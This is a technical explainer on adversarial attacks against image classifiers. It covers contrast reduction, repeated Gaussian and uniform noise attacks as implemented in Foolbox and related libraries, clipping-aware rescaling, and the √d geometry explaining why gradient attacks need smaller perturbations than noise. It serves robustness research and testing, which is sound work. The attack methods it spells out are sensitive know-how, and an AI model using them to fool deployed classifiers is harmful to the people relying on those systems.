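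Lorenz and colleagues doubt that this ranking is a good guide to practical security. They trained a simple detector to recognise altered images from their frequency patterns. On CIFAR-10, one version of it caught every AutoAttack image in the test but missed about half of those made by DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that works. They conclude that AutoAttack at 8/255 is "unrealistically strong" and too easy to detect. The same detector also caught every FGSM, BIM and PGD image, so AutoAttack isn't the only attack with this weakness. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector, but an attacker who knew about it could include it in the loss and follow the gradient of both the classifier and the detector.

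## Contrast reduction: moving every pixel towards grey

Contrast reduction mixes the image with a uniform grey, so that dark pixels become lighter, light pixels become darker and the picture looks faded. For an image x and a target grey g,

x' = x + s(g − x)

where s is the fraction of the contrast that the attack removes. At s = 0 nothing changes, at s = 0.5 every pixel has moved halfway to the grey, and at s = 1 only a blank grey rectangle is left. In a colour image the formula applies to the red, green and blue values separately, so the colours fade too.

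Foolbox lets the user choose the target on a scale from 0, the darkest allowed value, to 1, the lightest, with a default of 0.5, or mid-grey. Baidu's *contrast reduction* (2019), part of the robustness-testing library Perceptron, always uses the midpoint. Baidu calls the procedure a "metric", and Rauber and colleagues write that it "probes the robustness of a model to contrast reduction". Both descriptions suggest that the procedure tests how well a model handles faded pictures more than it searches for the model's weakest point.

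### One direction for each image

The direction of the change, g − x, depends on the image and the target but not on the model. Two networks with different weights therefore receive the same series of faded images, whereas FGM would usually change the image differently for each. The attacker can use queries to the model only to choose s, which sets the size of the change.

How well this one direction works depends on its angle to the gradient. Under the linear approximation, FGM with an L2 budget of ε raises the loss by ε‖∇L‖₂, and contrast reduction of the same size raises it by that amount times the cosine of the angle between g − x and the gradient. If the cosine is negative, a small reduction in contrast increases the network's confidence in the correct class.

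The three-pixel classifier shows how this works. It has weights (2, −1, 2) and gives the image (0.8, 0.3, 0.5) a score of 0.6. At mid-grey, where every pixel is 0.5, the score is

2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 − 1.7 = −0.2

The score falls linearly from 0.6 to −0.2 as the image fades to grey, so it equals 0.6 − 0.8s and reaches zero at s = 0.75. Removing 75% of the contrast gives the image (0.575, 0.45, 0.5). The full distance to grey is the length of (−0.3, 0.2, 0), or 0.36, so the attack changes the image by three quarters of that, or 0.27. The gradient attack needed a change of only 0.20. The difference comes from the angle between the two attack directions, which has a cosine of 0.74, and 0.20 / 0.74 = 0.27.

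The choice of target makes a large difference on this image:

| Attack | Score at the target | Contrast removed at the boundary | L2 change at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGM | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0.20 |
| Fade to mid-grey | −0.2 | 75% | 0.27 |
| Fade to black | −1.7 | 26% | 0.26 |
| Fade to white | 1.3 | Never reaches it | None |

Fading to white raises the score, so it can't change the label however large the budget is. Fading to mid-grey also fails on other images. The classifier gives (0.2, 0.6, 0.5) a score of −0.9. If the label for that score is correct, fading the image to mid-grey only raises the score to −0.2, which leaves the label unchanged. FGM would change the label with an L2 perturbation of 0.3.

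This limit matters for any classifier when the budget is very large. Once all the contrast is gone, every test image is the same grey rectangle, and the model gives all of them the same label. On a test set with ten equally common classes, that label is right for 10% of the images, which is the robust accuracy under complete contrast reduction. A search that also tries partial fading can lower this figure only if some images whose true class matches the grey image's label are misclassified before they reach full grey. This can't happen to images that a linear classifier labels correctly at the start, because a linear classifier that gives two images the same label also gives that label to every image on the straight line between them.

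### Setting the size in advance

The simplest version applies a change of a given size. With an L2 budget of ε, the fraction is

s = ε / ‖g − x‖₂, or 1 if that is smaller

The cap at 1 stops the image at grey. Without it, a large budget would move the pixels past grey and turn the picture into a faint negative. The formula doesn't use the model, so the program needs no queries until it checks the final label.

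Foolbox's documentation describes its L2 version as using "a perturbation of the given size" and lists the target as its only setting, which fits this formula. *Adding Adversarial Attacks*, Foolbox's guide to writing new attacks, explains that an attack with a fixed ε returns a changed image and the library then checks whether the image is adversarial. The documentation of a tool that runs Foolbox attacks warns that some returned images "might not actually switch the class".

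On the three-pixel classifier, a budget of 0.2 gives s = 0.2/0.36 = 0.55 and a score of 0.16, so the attack fails. Raising the budget to 0.3 gives s = 0.83 and a score of −0.07, so it succeeds.

### Searching for the smallest reduction

The other two versions in Foolbox query the model to find the smallest s that changes the label. Both use mid-grey by default. One runs a binary search with 15 steps and the other a linear search with 1,000. The user can choose how to measure distance, but the choice shouldn't affect which image the search finds, because there is only one direction and the smallest s gives the smallest change in both L2 and L∞.

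A linear search tries s = 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and so on. Baidu's code does this. For each s, it computes (1 − s) times the image plus s times the grey and queries the model, and by default it stops at the first wrong label. On the three-pixel classifier, it would stop at the 751st query, with s = 0.751.

A binary search starts with the range from 0 to 1 and tests the midpoint. If the label there is wrong, the search continues in the lower half; otherwise, it continues in the upper half. Each query halves the range, so 15 queries narrow it to 1/32,768. This is about 33 times as precise as the linear search and takes a small fraction of the queries.

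But binary search relies on the label staying wrong once it has become wrong. The label does stay wrong with any linear classifier, but a deep network can return to the right label as the image fades further. Suppose a network mislabels an image when s is between 0.2 and 0.4, and again above 0.8. The binary search tests 0.5, gets the right label and moves to the upper half, where it settles just above 0.8. The linear search stops at about 0.2, a change a quarter as large. If the network labelled the image correctly everywhere above 0.4, the binary search would find no adversarial example.

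The fixed-size version has a similar weakness. On this network it succeeds at s = 0.3 but fails at s = 0.5, so a larger budget can produce a higher robust accuracy. A linear search avoids this, apart from errors in ranges of s narrower than a thousandth. According to Foolbox's guide, a search for the smallest change also runs only once, however many values of ε the user asks about.

Older results need care because the meaning of "epsilon" has changed. The 2017 version of Foolbox had a single contrast attack, which searched for the smallest change. In a later version, the attack uses 1,000 contrast levels by default, and the documentation defines epsilon as "one minus the contrast level". Baidu's code uses the same definition. In these programs, epsilon is the fraction s, not a perturbation budget. An epsilon of 0.3 removes 30% of the contrast from any image, whereas an L2 budget of 0.3 removes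 about 2% from a typical handwritten digit, as calculated next.

### How far a budget goes on MNIST

If each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image is exactly 0 or 1, each is 0.5 away from mid-grey, and the L2 distance from the image to grey is

√(784 × 0.5²) = 28 × 0.5 = 14

This is the same for every black-and-white image of that size, whichever digit it contains. An L2 budget of 2 therefore removes one seventh of the contrast:

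| L2 budget | Contrast removed | Black becomes | White becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 7 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 14 or more | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At a budget of 2, the digit is almost as clear as before because the pixels change by only 0.07. The attack has to spread its budget over all 784 pixels, whether or not they affect the label.

Much of the change from fading an MNIST image to grey is added brightness rather than lost contrast. For a black-and-white image with 13% white pixels, which gives about the average brightness of MNIST, the squared distance to mid-grey is 14² = 196. About 107 of this comes from raising the average brightness and only 89 from bringing the pixels closer together. An attack that faded each image towards its own average brightness would have a distance of only 9.4 to cover, so a budget of 2 would remove 21%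 of the contrast instead of 14%. If a model's predictions change when images are faded to grey, the brighter background may be the cause.

The choice of norm also matters. Mądry and colleagues gave their digit networks an L∞ budget of 0.3, which would let an attacker change every pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range. Using the full budget to move pixels towards grey would remove 60% of the contrast and produce an L2 change of 8.4.

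The same L2 budget removes a smaller share of the contrast from larger images. If the pixel values of a colour photograph are typically 0.25 from mid-grey, the distance to grey is about 14 for a 32 × 32 image and about 97 for a 224 × 224 image. A budget of 2 removes 14% of the contrast from the small photograph and 2% from the large one. The same budget also removes a larger share from low-contrast images. A 28 × 28 image with pixels of 0.4 and 0.6 is only 2.8 from grey, so a budget of 2 removes 71% of its contrast.

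### Why some networks barely react

On some networks, contrast reduction never works before the image is completely grey. These networks have inputs centred on the target grey (the program first subtracts g from every pixel) and layers without bias terms, the constants that a layer normally adds to its weighted sums.

Call the centred image u = x − g. After contrast reduction it becomes

x' − g = (1 − s)(x − g) = (1 − s)u

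Fading is now just multiplication by c = 1 − s. A layer without biases computes weighted sums, so multiplying its input by c multiplies its output by c. The next operation in most networks is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. It also passes the factor through unchanged, because ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z) for any positive c. So do convolutions, average pooling and max pooling. By the last layer, the network has multiplied every class score by c:

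f(cu) = c × f(u)

The highest score stays the highest, so the label doesn't change. Suppose the scores are 5, 3 and 1. Halving the image's contrast reduces them to 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. The softmax probability of the first class falls from 87% to 67%, so the loss rises even though the label is the same. The scores tie only at s = 1, where they all become zero.

Resistance to contrast reduction doesn't make a network robust. In centred form, the three-pixel classifier's score is w·u − 0.2, where −0.2 is the score at mid-grey. Contrast reduction works on this classifier only because that constant doesn't shrink as the image fades. Without it, the example image would have a score of 0.8, and fading would give 0.8(1 − s), which never falls below zero. FGM would still change the label, with an L2 change of 0.8/3 = 0.27.

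Biases have the same effect in deeper networks. A layer with bias b computes ReLU(cWu + b), which equals c × ReLU(Wu + b/c). Applying this to each layer in turn shows that multiplying the contrast by c changes the label exactly when dividing every bias by c would. Removing half the contrast is therefore equivalent to doubling every bias, and removing one seventh, as a budget of 2 does on MNIST, is equivalent to making every bias a sixth larger. Whether that changes a label depends on the size of the biases and the image's distance from the decision boundary.

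Many networks don't centre their inputs on mid-grey. If the pixels are scaled from 0 to 1, then Wx = Wu + Wg, and Wg acts as another bias in the first layer. It can be large even if the network has no biases. For such a network, the harmless direction is towards black, because black pixels have the value 0. Programs often subtract the average brightness of the training images instead, about 0.13 for MNIST, and the harmless target is then a dark grey.

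Normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside a network, also break the equal scaling, though the result depends on the type. Batch normalisation subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, both of which are constant after training. The subtraction therefore acts like a bias, as does the constant that the layer usually adds afterwards. Layer normalisation computes its mean and standard deviation from the current image. If the layers before it have no biases and the inputs are centred on the target, both numbers shrink by the same factor c as the values being normalised, so the division cancels c. The class scores then stay almost the same, even if later layers have biases. The cancellation fails only at very low contrast, where the small constant that programs add to avoid dividing by zero becomes important. If the earlier layers do have biases, c does not cancel exactly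 and the label can change.

Most practical networks have biases, so the scaling argument is at best approximately true of them. Some indirect evidence suggests that the approximation can be good. Reducing the contrast of an adversarial image x + δ shrinks δ by the same factor as the rest of the image, so a network whose predictions didn't depend on contrast would still misclassify it. Kurakin and colleagues found something close to this on Inception v3, where changing the contrast undid less than 5% of successful FGSM and BIM attacks.

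## Repeated Gaussian and uniform noise: drawing until the label changes

Contrast reduction tries one direction on each image. Repeated additive noise tries up to 100 random directions and stops at the first one that changes the label. Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, describe a noise test as a "naive adversarial attack" that draws its perturbation independently of the image. For an image x and a budget ε, the procedure is:

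```
query the clean image; if its label is already wrong, count a success and stop

repeat up to 100 times:
    z  = one random number for each pixel value
    δ  = ε · z / ‖z‖
    x' = x + δ, with every pixel clipped to its valid range
    query the label of x'
    if the label is wrong, keep x' and stop
```

The check on the clean image and the limit of 100 draws are defaults that the user can change. Foolbox has used them since at least version 3.0.0.

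The three-pixel classifier gives the example image (0.8, 0.3, 0.5) a score of 0.6, and the L2 budget is 0.3. If the first draw is z = (−0.8, 0.4, 0.8), its length is 1.2, so the program divides it by 4 to get the change (−0.2, 0.1, 0.2). The new image has a score of 0.5 and keeps its label. If the second draw is (−0.6, 1.2, −1.2), its length is 1.8, so the program divides it by 6 to get (−0.1, 0.2, −0.2). The score falls to −0.2, the label changes, and the attack stops. The first draw had lowered the score a little, but the program checks only the label, so it couldn't use that drop to choose the second draw.

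### Gaussian and uniform draws

The three versions differ in how they draw z and how they measure its length. The L2 Gaussian version draws each entry of z from a normal distribution and divides z by its Euclidean length. The L2 uniform version draws each entry uniformly from −1 to 1 and divides z in the same way. The L∞ uniform version also draws uniformly from −1 to 1 but divides z by its largest absolute entry, so one pixel changes by exactly ε and the others by less.

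Scaling Gaussian noise to a fixed L2 length gives a uniformly random direction. With two pixels, the probability density of drawing the pair (a, b) is proportional to

e^(−a²/2) × e^(−b²/2) = e^(−(a² + b²)/2)

This depends only on the distance of (a, b) from zero, so every direction is equally likely. The same holds for any number of pixels, because the exponents add up to the squared length. Dividing the draw by its length then fixes its size without changing its direction. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Source code for rai_toolbox.perturbations.init* uses the same fact to pick a random point inside an L2 ball. It draws two more Gaussian numbers than the point has coordinates, divides them all by their joint length and discards the extra two, which spreads the points evenly through the ball instead of over its surface.

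Uniform draws favour some directions. With two pixels, they fill a square whose corners are √2 times as far from the centre as the midpoints of its sides. A thin slice pointing at a corner therefore has twice the area of an equally narrow one pointing at the midpoint of a side, so diagonal directions are drawn twice as often as horizontal or vertical ones.

On a 28 × 28 image this preference makes almost no difference. The squared length of a uniform draw is the sum of 784 terms that average one third, so the length varies by less than 2% between draws. The program therefore always divides by nearly the same number, and the pixel changes stay almost independent, with a standard deviation of ε/28. Gaussian noise of the same L2 size has the same standard deviation. Under the linear approximation, the effect on the loss is a weighted sum of the pixel changes. By the central limit theorem, this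 sum is close to normally distributed, with a spread that depends only on the weights and that standard deviation. The two kinds of noise should therefore fool a model about equally often.

An exception is possible if a few pixels have nearly all the influence. The largest change in a Gaussian draw is then about twice the largest in a uniform one:

| Version, on a 28 × 28 image | L2 length before clipping | Largest change to one pixel |
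|---|---|---|
| L2 Gaussian | ε | About 0.12ε |
| L2 uniform | ε | About 0.06ε |
| L∞ uniform | About 16ε | ε |

The choice between L2 and L∞ matters far more than the choice between Gaussian and uniform noise. At a budget of 0.5, L∞ uniform noise has an L2 norm of about 8, sixteen times that of L2 uniform noise.

### One draw and a hundred

Let p be the probability that a single draw changes the label of a given image. The draws are independent, so the probability that k of them all fail is (1 − p)^k, and the attack succeeds with probability

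1 − (1 − p)^k

| p | Success with 1 draw | Success with 100 draws | Draws needed for an even chance | Average draws used, with a limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 693 | 95 |
| 1% | 1% | 63.4% | 69 | 63 |
| 10% | 10% | 99.997% | 7 | 10 |

When the probability p that a single noise draw changes the label is very small, the default limit of 100 draws makes success nearly 100 times as likely. The probability of success passes one half at p = 0.7%, so the attack's success rate is roughly the share of images for which at least 1 in 150 noise patterns changes the label.

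On the three-pixel classifier, p has an exact value for Gaussian noise. In three dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and a fixed one is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. The score falls by 3ε times the cosine of the angle to the best direction, and it has to fall by more than 0.6, so

p = (1 − 0.2/ε) / 2

for any budget above 0.2. At ε = 0.3, one draw in six works. At ε = 0.25, one in ten does, and a hundred draws almost never fail. At ε = 0.2 or below, p is zero and no number of draws will help, because even the gradient direction only just reaches the boundary. These odds are much better than noise gets on a real image, where nearly all random directions are almost perpendicular to the gradient.

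Many noise tests make only one draw. Torchattacks, a library of attacks for PyTorch models, adds Gaussian noise once, with a default standard deviation of 0.1. On a 28 × 28 image, this noise has an L2 length of about 2.8 before clipping. The error rate in such a test estimates the average of p over the test images. This is a suitable measure for accidental noise, such as camera interference, where the model classifies each picture once. Repeated draws represent an attacker who can try many patterns in private and submit the one that worked.

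The success rate for one draw per image doesn't determine the rate for repeated draws, which also depends on how p, the chance that one draw fools the network, varies between images. Suppose one draw per image fools each of two networks on 1% of images. On the first network, p is 1% for every image, and a hundred draws fool it on 63% of them. On the second, p is 10% for the one image in ten that lies close to the decision boundary and zero for the rest, so a hundred draws fool it on only 10%.

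According to the CleverHans documentation, the library's noise attack becomes a random search when combined with a function that bundles several attacks. In Foolbox, every attack has a "repeat" method that runs it a set number of times and returns the best result. That method also works for PGD, so comparing one run of PGD with a hundred draws of noise gives noise more attempts, though the number of passes through the model is similar.

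Baidu's *Source code for perceptron.benchmarks.additive_noise* (2019) gradually raises the noise level instead of drawing repeatedly at one size. If such a program draws new noise at each level, the noise level it reports depends partly on chance and partly on how finely the user divides the levels. More levels mean more draws at small sizes, and so more chances of an early success.

The formula assumes a model that always gives the same label to the same image. Some models are partly random, so the attack can count a random error as a success. If a model gives a random wrong answer to 1% of queries, the attack will "succeed" on 63% of images within a hundred draws even if the noise has no effect. Nearly all of the saved images will get the right label when queried again, so one extra query per image detects most of these false successes. The FAQ in Foolbox's older documentation lists non-deterministic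 models among the reasons a returned adversarial example may not fool the model.

### What clipping removes

If every pixel in an image is exactly 0 or 1, clipping cancels about half of the random changes and leaves the rest unchanged. The expected squared length of the noise falls from ε² to ε²/2, so the length falls to about ε/√2. Noise with a nominal L2 size of 2 shrinks to about 1.4, and with 784 pixels almost every draw ends up between 1.3 and 1.55.

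Handwritten digits come close to this case. An ordinary photograph has fewer pixels at the extremes and loses less.

Clipping also changes the direction of the noise, which is no longer uniformly random. On a black-and-white image, all the changes left after clipping point towards grey, so the noise is partly a mild contrast-reduction attack. For Gaussian noise with a nominal size of 2, the average of these changes is the same as a 6% reduction in contrast, which has an L2 length of 0.8. The remaining random part has a length of about 1.2.

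A larger scale compensates for the lost length but also causes more clipping. The task is to find the scale η for which the change has the right size after clipping:

‖clip(x + ηδ) − x‖ = ε

Rauber and colleagues' 2017 noise attacks used a binary search over η, which gives an approximate answer. Rauber and Bethge found a way to compute it exactly. Let rᵢ be the room that pixel i has before it reaches the limit it is heading for. The pixel's squared change is η²δᵢ² until it reaches the limit and rᵢ² from then on. The total squared change is therefore a series of straight lines when plotted against η², with a bend wherever a pixel runs out of room. The program:

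1. computes the value of η² at which each pixel reaches its limit, which is rᵢ²/δᵢ²;
2. sorts these values from smallest to largest;
3. adds up the total squared change from one bend to the next until it passes ε²;
4. solves for η² on the straight line where that happens.

For example, take the image (0.8, 0.3, 0.5), a budget of 0.45 and the noise (0.3, −0.15, 0.3), which has that length. The first pixel can increase by only 0.2 before reaching 1, so clipping shortens the change to 0.39. When the noise is scaled by η, the clipped pixel contributes 0.04 to the squared length and the other two contribute 0.1125η². Setting the total equal to 0.45² = 0.2025 gives η² = 1.44 and η = 1.20. The corrected change is (0.2, −0.18, 0.36), which has a length of 0.45.

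The correction needs no queries to the model. Rauber and Bethge write that it makes the noise attacks more effective and faster, but they report no measurements of either. For black-and-white images, the calculation above makes the corrected scale about √2 times the ordinary one, so ordinary noise at a budget of 2 should fool a model about as often as corrected noise at 1.4. How many more images the larger noise would fool depends on the network.

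Foolbox's plain L2 noise doesn't correct for clipping. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native* lists clipping-aware noise as a new feature of version 3.1.0. Version 3.0.0 was a complete rewrite, and results from the 3.0 releases probably come from uncorrected noise, unlike results from 2017.

The Foolbox documentation lists no clipping-aware version of the L∞ attack, and one would make little difference. After clipping, about half the pixels in a black-and-white image still move inwards, and the largest of those changes is almost exactly ε. Clipping does, however, reduce the L2 norm of L∞ noise by the same factor of about √2.

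Clipping shortens noise perturbations, and it can also shorten FGM's, since FGM's single step may push a black pixel below zero. BIM and PGD measure the total change after clipping, so their later steps can make up for length lost in an earlier one.

### When every draw fails

In older versions of Foolbox, a failed attack produced no image, so anyone who saved the output had only successful attacks. The FAQ describes a failed result as "None" with an infinite distance, and a batch-attack example in the older documentation states that every adversarial example returned is guaranteed to be adversarial.

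Foolbox 3 returns an image for every input, along with true-or-false flags that show which attacks succeeded. Code that connects another library to Foolbox has to handle both. SecML's code, for example, unpacks the flags as a separate output.

A failed FGM attack returns the image that FGM changed, but the documentation doesn't specify which image repeated noise returns after a hundred failed draws. A simple implementation would start with the clean image as the result and replace it only when a draw succeeds, so each failure would return the original image without noise. Users can check for this by subtracting the inputs from the outputs and looking for differences of zero.

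This has no effect on robust accuracy when the same model is both attacked and tested, because an initially correct image on which every draw failed counts as correct either way. It would distort a transfer experiment. Suppose a researcher runs repeated noise against network A on 1,000 images. A labels 980 of them correctly, and the attack succeeds on 50 of those. The other 930 come back clean, and so do the 20 that A got wrong from the start. The researcher then gives the whole batch to network B, which is right on 98% of clean images and mislabels 20 of the 50 noisy ones:

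| Images given to B | Number | B labels correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Returned clean | 950 | 931 |
| With noise that fooled A | 50 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 961 |

B misclassifies 40% of the images with added noise, but there are only 50 of them, so its overall accuracy falls only from 98% to 96.1%. This small drop mostly reflects how rarely the attack worked on A, rather than weak transfer. With a larger budget, the attack would succeed on more images, B would be tested on more noisy images, and transfer would appear to improve for that reason alone.

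The same batch would also make noise look weaker than FGM for a reason unrelated to the direction of the change. FGM returns an altered image even when it fails on A, and that image may still fool B. To compare the two fairly, a researcher can use the flags to keep only the images that fooled A and report how many there were. This selection is also biased, because images that random noise can push over A's boundary were probably close to it already, and B may also be prone to misclassify them. Testing B on those 50 images with fresh noise of the same size would separate this bias from any effect of the particular noise patterns that fooled A. If B still gets about 40% wrong, those patterns are no better at fooling B than fresh noise.

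## Why following the gradient takes a smaller change than adding noise

Even with a hundred tries, repeated noise usually needs a much larger change to a real image than a single gradient step does, mainly because images have so many pixels. On a linear classifier with d pixel values, a typical random change has to be roughly √d times as long as the best one to move the score by the same amount. Readers need to convert the budgets to the same unit to see this in published results, because four of the six attacks come in both L2 and L∞ versions.

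### Converting between norms

The squared L2 norm of a change δ is a sum of d squares. One of them is the square of the largest pixel change, so the sum is at least ‖δ‖∞². None of them is larger than that, so the sum is at most d‖δ‖∞². Taking square roots gives

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d ‖δ‖∞

The two norms are equal when only one pixel changes. The L2 norm is √d times as large when every pixel changes by the same amount, which is what FGSM does wherever the gradient isn't zero. Before clipping, which shortens the changes on images with many black or white pixels, the conversion works out as follows:

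| Images | d | L2 length of an FGSM step of 0.2 | Average L2 length of L∞ uniform noise of size 1 | Typical pixel change for an L2 budget of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 5.6 | 16 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 11 | 32 | 0.04 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 78 | 224 | 0.005 |

The same ε therefore allows changes of different sizes in different norms. If a paper compares L2 noise with L∞ PGD on MNIST at the same ε, PGD's change can be up to 28 times as large in L2 norm. This larger change, rather than the gradient, may explain most of PGD's success.

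### How far a random direction moves the score

Suppose a linear classifier has weights w and an image lies at L2 distance D from its boundary. A change of length r lowers the score by r‖w‖₂ times the cosine of its angle to the direction that lowers the score fastest. FGM moves in that direction, so its cosine is 1 and it reaches the boundary at r = D.

For noise, the cosine is the coordinate of a random unit vector along the best direction. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1, and since all directions are equally likely, each square averages 1/d. A typical cosine is therefore about 1/√d in size, and half the time it has the wrong sign. Noise typically has to be about √d times as long as FGM's change to move the score as far.

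With many pixels, the cosine is close to normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1/√d. One draw of length r then crosses the boundary with probability

p = Φ(−D√d / r)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below t.

On the three-pixel classifier, D is 0.2 for the example image, and contrast reduction needed a change with an L2 length of 0.27. Noise of that length succeeds if its cosine is above 0.2/0.27 = 0.74, which is true of 13% of random directions in three dimensions. In 784 dimensions the share is about 10^−137, so no feasible number of draws would find such a direction. With the boundary still 0.2 away, the noise would need a length of about 5 to keep the 13% chance.

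Repeated draws help, but not by much. A hundred draws have an even chance of success when p is 0.7%, which happens at r = D√d/2.46:

| Number of pixel values | Noise length for an even chance in 100 draws, if D = 0.2 | Multiple of FGM's change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.203 | 1.01 |
| 784 | 2.3 | 11 |
| 3,072 | 4.5 | 23 |
| 150,528 | 32 | 158 |

Raising the limit from a hundred draws to a million only increases the 2.46 to 4.83, so ten thousand times as many draws reduce the length of the noise needed by only about half.

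Contrast reduction can move each image in only one direction, towards mid-grey. If that direction were no better aligned with the gradient than a random one, the cosine between them would typically be about 1/28 in size on MNIST. The whole path to mid-grey is 14 long, so even with the right sign, the fade would reach a flat boundary only if D were below 0.5. But the direction towards grey isn't random, and its cosine could be much larger if the network reacts strongly to overall brightness.

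### The gap in L∞

With an L∞ budget, the best change lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁. Uniform noise moves each pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε, which has a standard deviation of ε/√3. The pixels move independently, so the variances of their effects add up, and the total effect on the score has a standard deviation of ε‖w‖₂/√3. The worst case is larger than this by a factor of

√3 ‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂

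If all the weights have the same size, ‖w‖₁ is √d times ‖w‖₂ and the factor is √(3d), or about 48 for MNIST and 96 for CIFAR-10. The √3 reflects the smaller length of the noise, which changes most pixels by less than the maximum allowed. The √d comes from the direction of the changes. FGSM's pixel changes all move the score the same way, so their combined effect grows in proportion to d, while the effects of random changes mostly cancel and grow only as √d. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the effect of these aligned changes to "accidental steganography", in which a linear model responds to the faint signal that matches its weights even when other signals in the image are much stronger.

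Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) explain in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* that the L∞ gap depends on how evenly the weights are spread. For weights in a random direction, ‖w‖₁ is about 0.8√d times ‖w‖₂, which lowers the CIFAR-10 factor from 96 to 77. If all the weight is on a single pixel, the two norms are equal and the advantage nearly disappears. Uniform noise with a budget 10% above the minimum would then succeed in 4.5% of draws, so a hundred draws would almost always include a success. In L2, the spread of the weights does not change how well Gaussian noise works, because the noise is equally likely to point in any direction.

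Franceschi and colleagues tested their predictions on a linear classifier for MNIST digits and on VGG-19, a deep network for ImageNet photographs. They looked for the noise size at which 1.5% of draws changed the label. They fitted the one constant in their formula to the linear classifier, and the formula also gave accurate predictions for the deep network across a range of norms. They then applied the formula to quantisation, the rounding of pixel values to a few levels, which acts much like L∞ uniform noise. Most photographs kept their label with as few as 3 bits, although the damage was easy to see.

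### Measurements on linear classifiers and deep networks

The √d relation for linear classifiers goes back to *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015). They trained a linear support vector machine to tell handwritten 4s from 5s, after scaling every image to an L2 length of 1. The average distance to the boundary was 0.08. Noise had to reach an average length of 0.97, about 12 times that distance, before 1% of draws changed the label. The normal approximation above also gives a ratio of 12 (28/2.33). A noise length of 0.97 is greater than the average distance of 0.72 from a training image to the nearest image of the other digit. Two classifiers with curved boundaries, based on second- and third-degree polynomials, had ratios of 11 and 10.

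This ratio doesn't explain why the boundary is so close to the images. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard argue separately that if a linear classifier rarely makes mistakes, the average distance from an image to its boundary can't be much more than half the distance between the average images of the two classes. This assumes equally common classes and a classifier with no offset. In their toy example, one class of images has a vertical line and the other a horizontal line, and every pixel in the first class is also very slightly brighter. A linear classifier can label every image correctly by adding up the brightness of the pixels, but a tiny change in brightness fools it. In the 2 × 2 version, a quadratic classifier that recognises the line's direction has its boundary 0.71 away, however small the difference in brightness between the classes.

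*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the relation to deep networks and to attacks that are only partly random. Its "semi-random" attacker draws m random directions and then finds the smallest change that works among all combinations of them. This attack is noise along a random line, in either direction, when m = 1, and is unrestricted when m = d. The part of the gradient that lies within m random directions has about √(m/d) of the full length, so for a flat boundary, the smallest change that works is about √(d/m) times the distance to the boundary.

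They checked this on four combinations of network and image set, with 1,000 images each. In the table, 1 means that the prediction was exactly right on average, and the figure after ± is the standard deviation:

| Network | m = d/4 | m = d/16 | m = d/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
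| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

These measurements don't include pure noise (m = 1), since the smallest value of m is about 8 for MNIST and about 1,500 for ImageNet. An average would be useless at m = 1, because some random lines run almost parallel to the boundary, and for a flat boundary the average distance along a random line is infinite. The theorem does cover m = 1, but its limits there are wide. They run from 0.31√d to 33√d when δ, the parameter that sets the theorem's chance of failure, is 0.05.

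The theorem also helps separate the value of feedback from the value of more tries. Suppose an attacker draws a hundred random directions on MNIST. Trying them one at a time, as repeated noise does, requires a change about 11 times the distance to the boundary for an even chance that at least one succeeds. Combining the same hundred directions in the best proportions requires a change only √(784/100) = 2.8 times that distance. To find those proportions, the attacker must know how strongly each direction affects the score, which a single label doesn't reveal.

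Fawzi and colleagues needed plainly visible noise to make VGG-F classify one ImageNet photograph of a cauliflower as "artichoke". Searching across ten random directions should reduce the required change to about a third of that size, and the change they found this way was much harder to see. They also built a change entirely from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". It made a network classify an image as "pineapple", though the altered image looked the same as the original.

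The theorem applies to a curved boundary only if the curvature is small enough. At each point on the boundary, Fawzi and colleagues take the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there without crossing it. They define the curvature as one divided by the radius of the smallest of these balls. The curvature times the distance from the image to the boundary must be below a small constant times m/d. For pure noise on MNIST, again with δ = 0.05, the smallest ball would need a radius at least about four million times that distance.

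That condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a network may follow the √d rule without meeting it. Fawzi and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices, in which the boundaries looked almost flat except where boundaries of different classes met. They didn't estimate the full curvature, which is difficult with so many dimensions. The evidence that the √d rule holds for pure noise on deep networks is therefore mostly experimental.

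### From noise errors to the distance of the boundary

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the same geometry in the other direction. They counted how often noise fools a network and predicted from that how close the boundary is. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ in each pixel also has a standard deviation of σ along the gradient, whatever the number of pixels. It crosses a flat boundary at distance D with probability μ = Φ(−D/σ). Solving for the distance gives

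D = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

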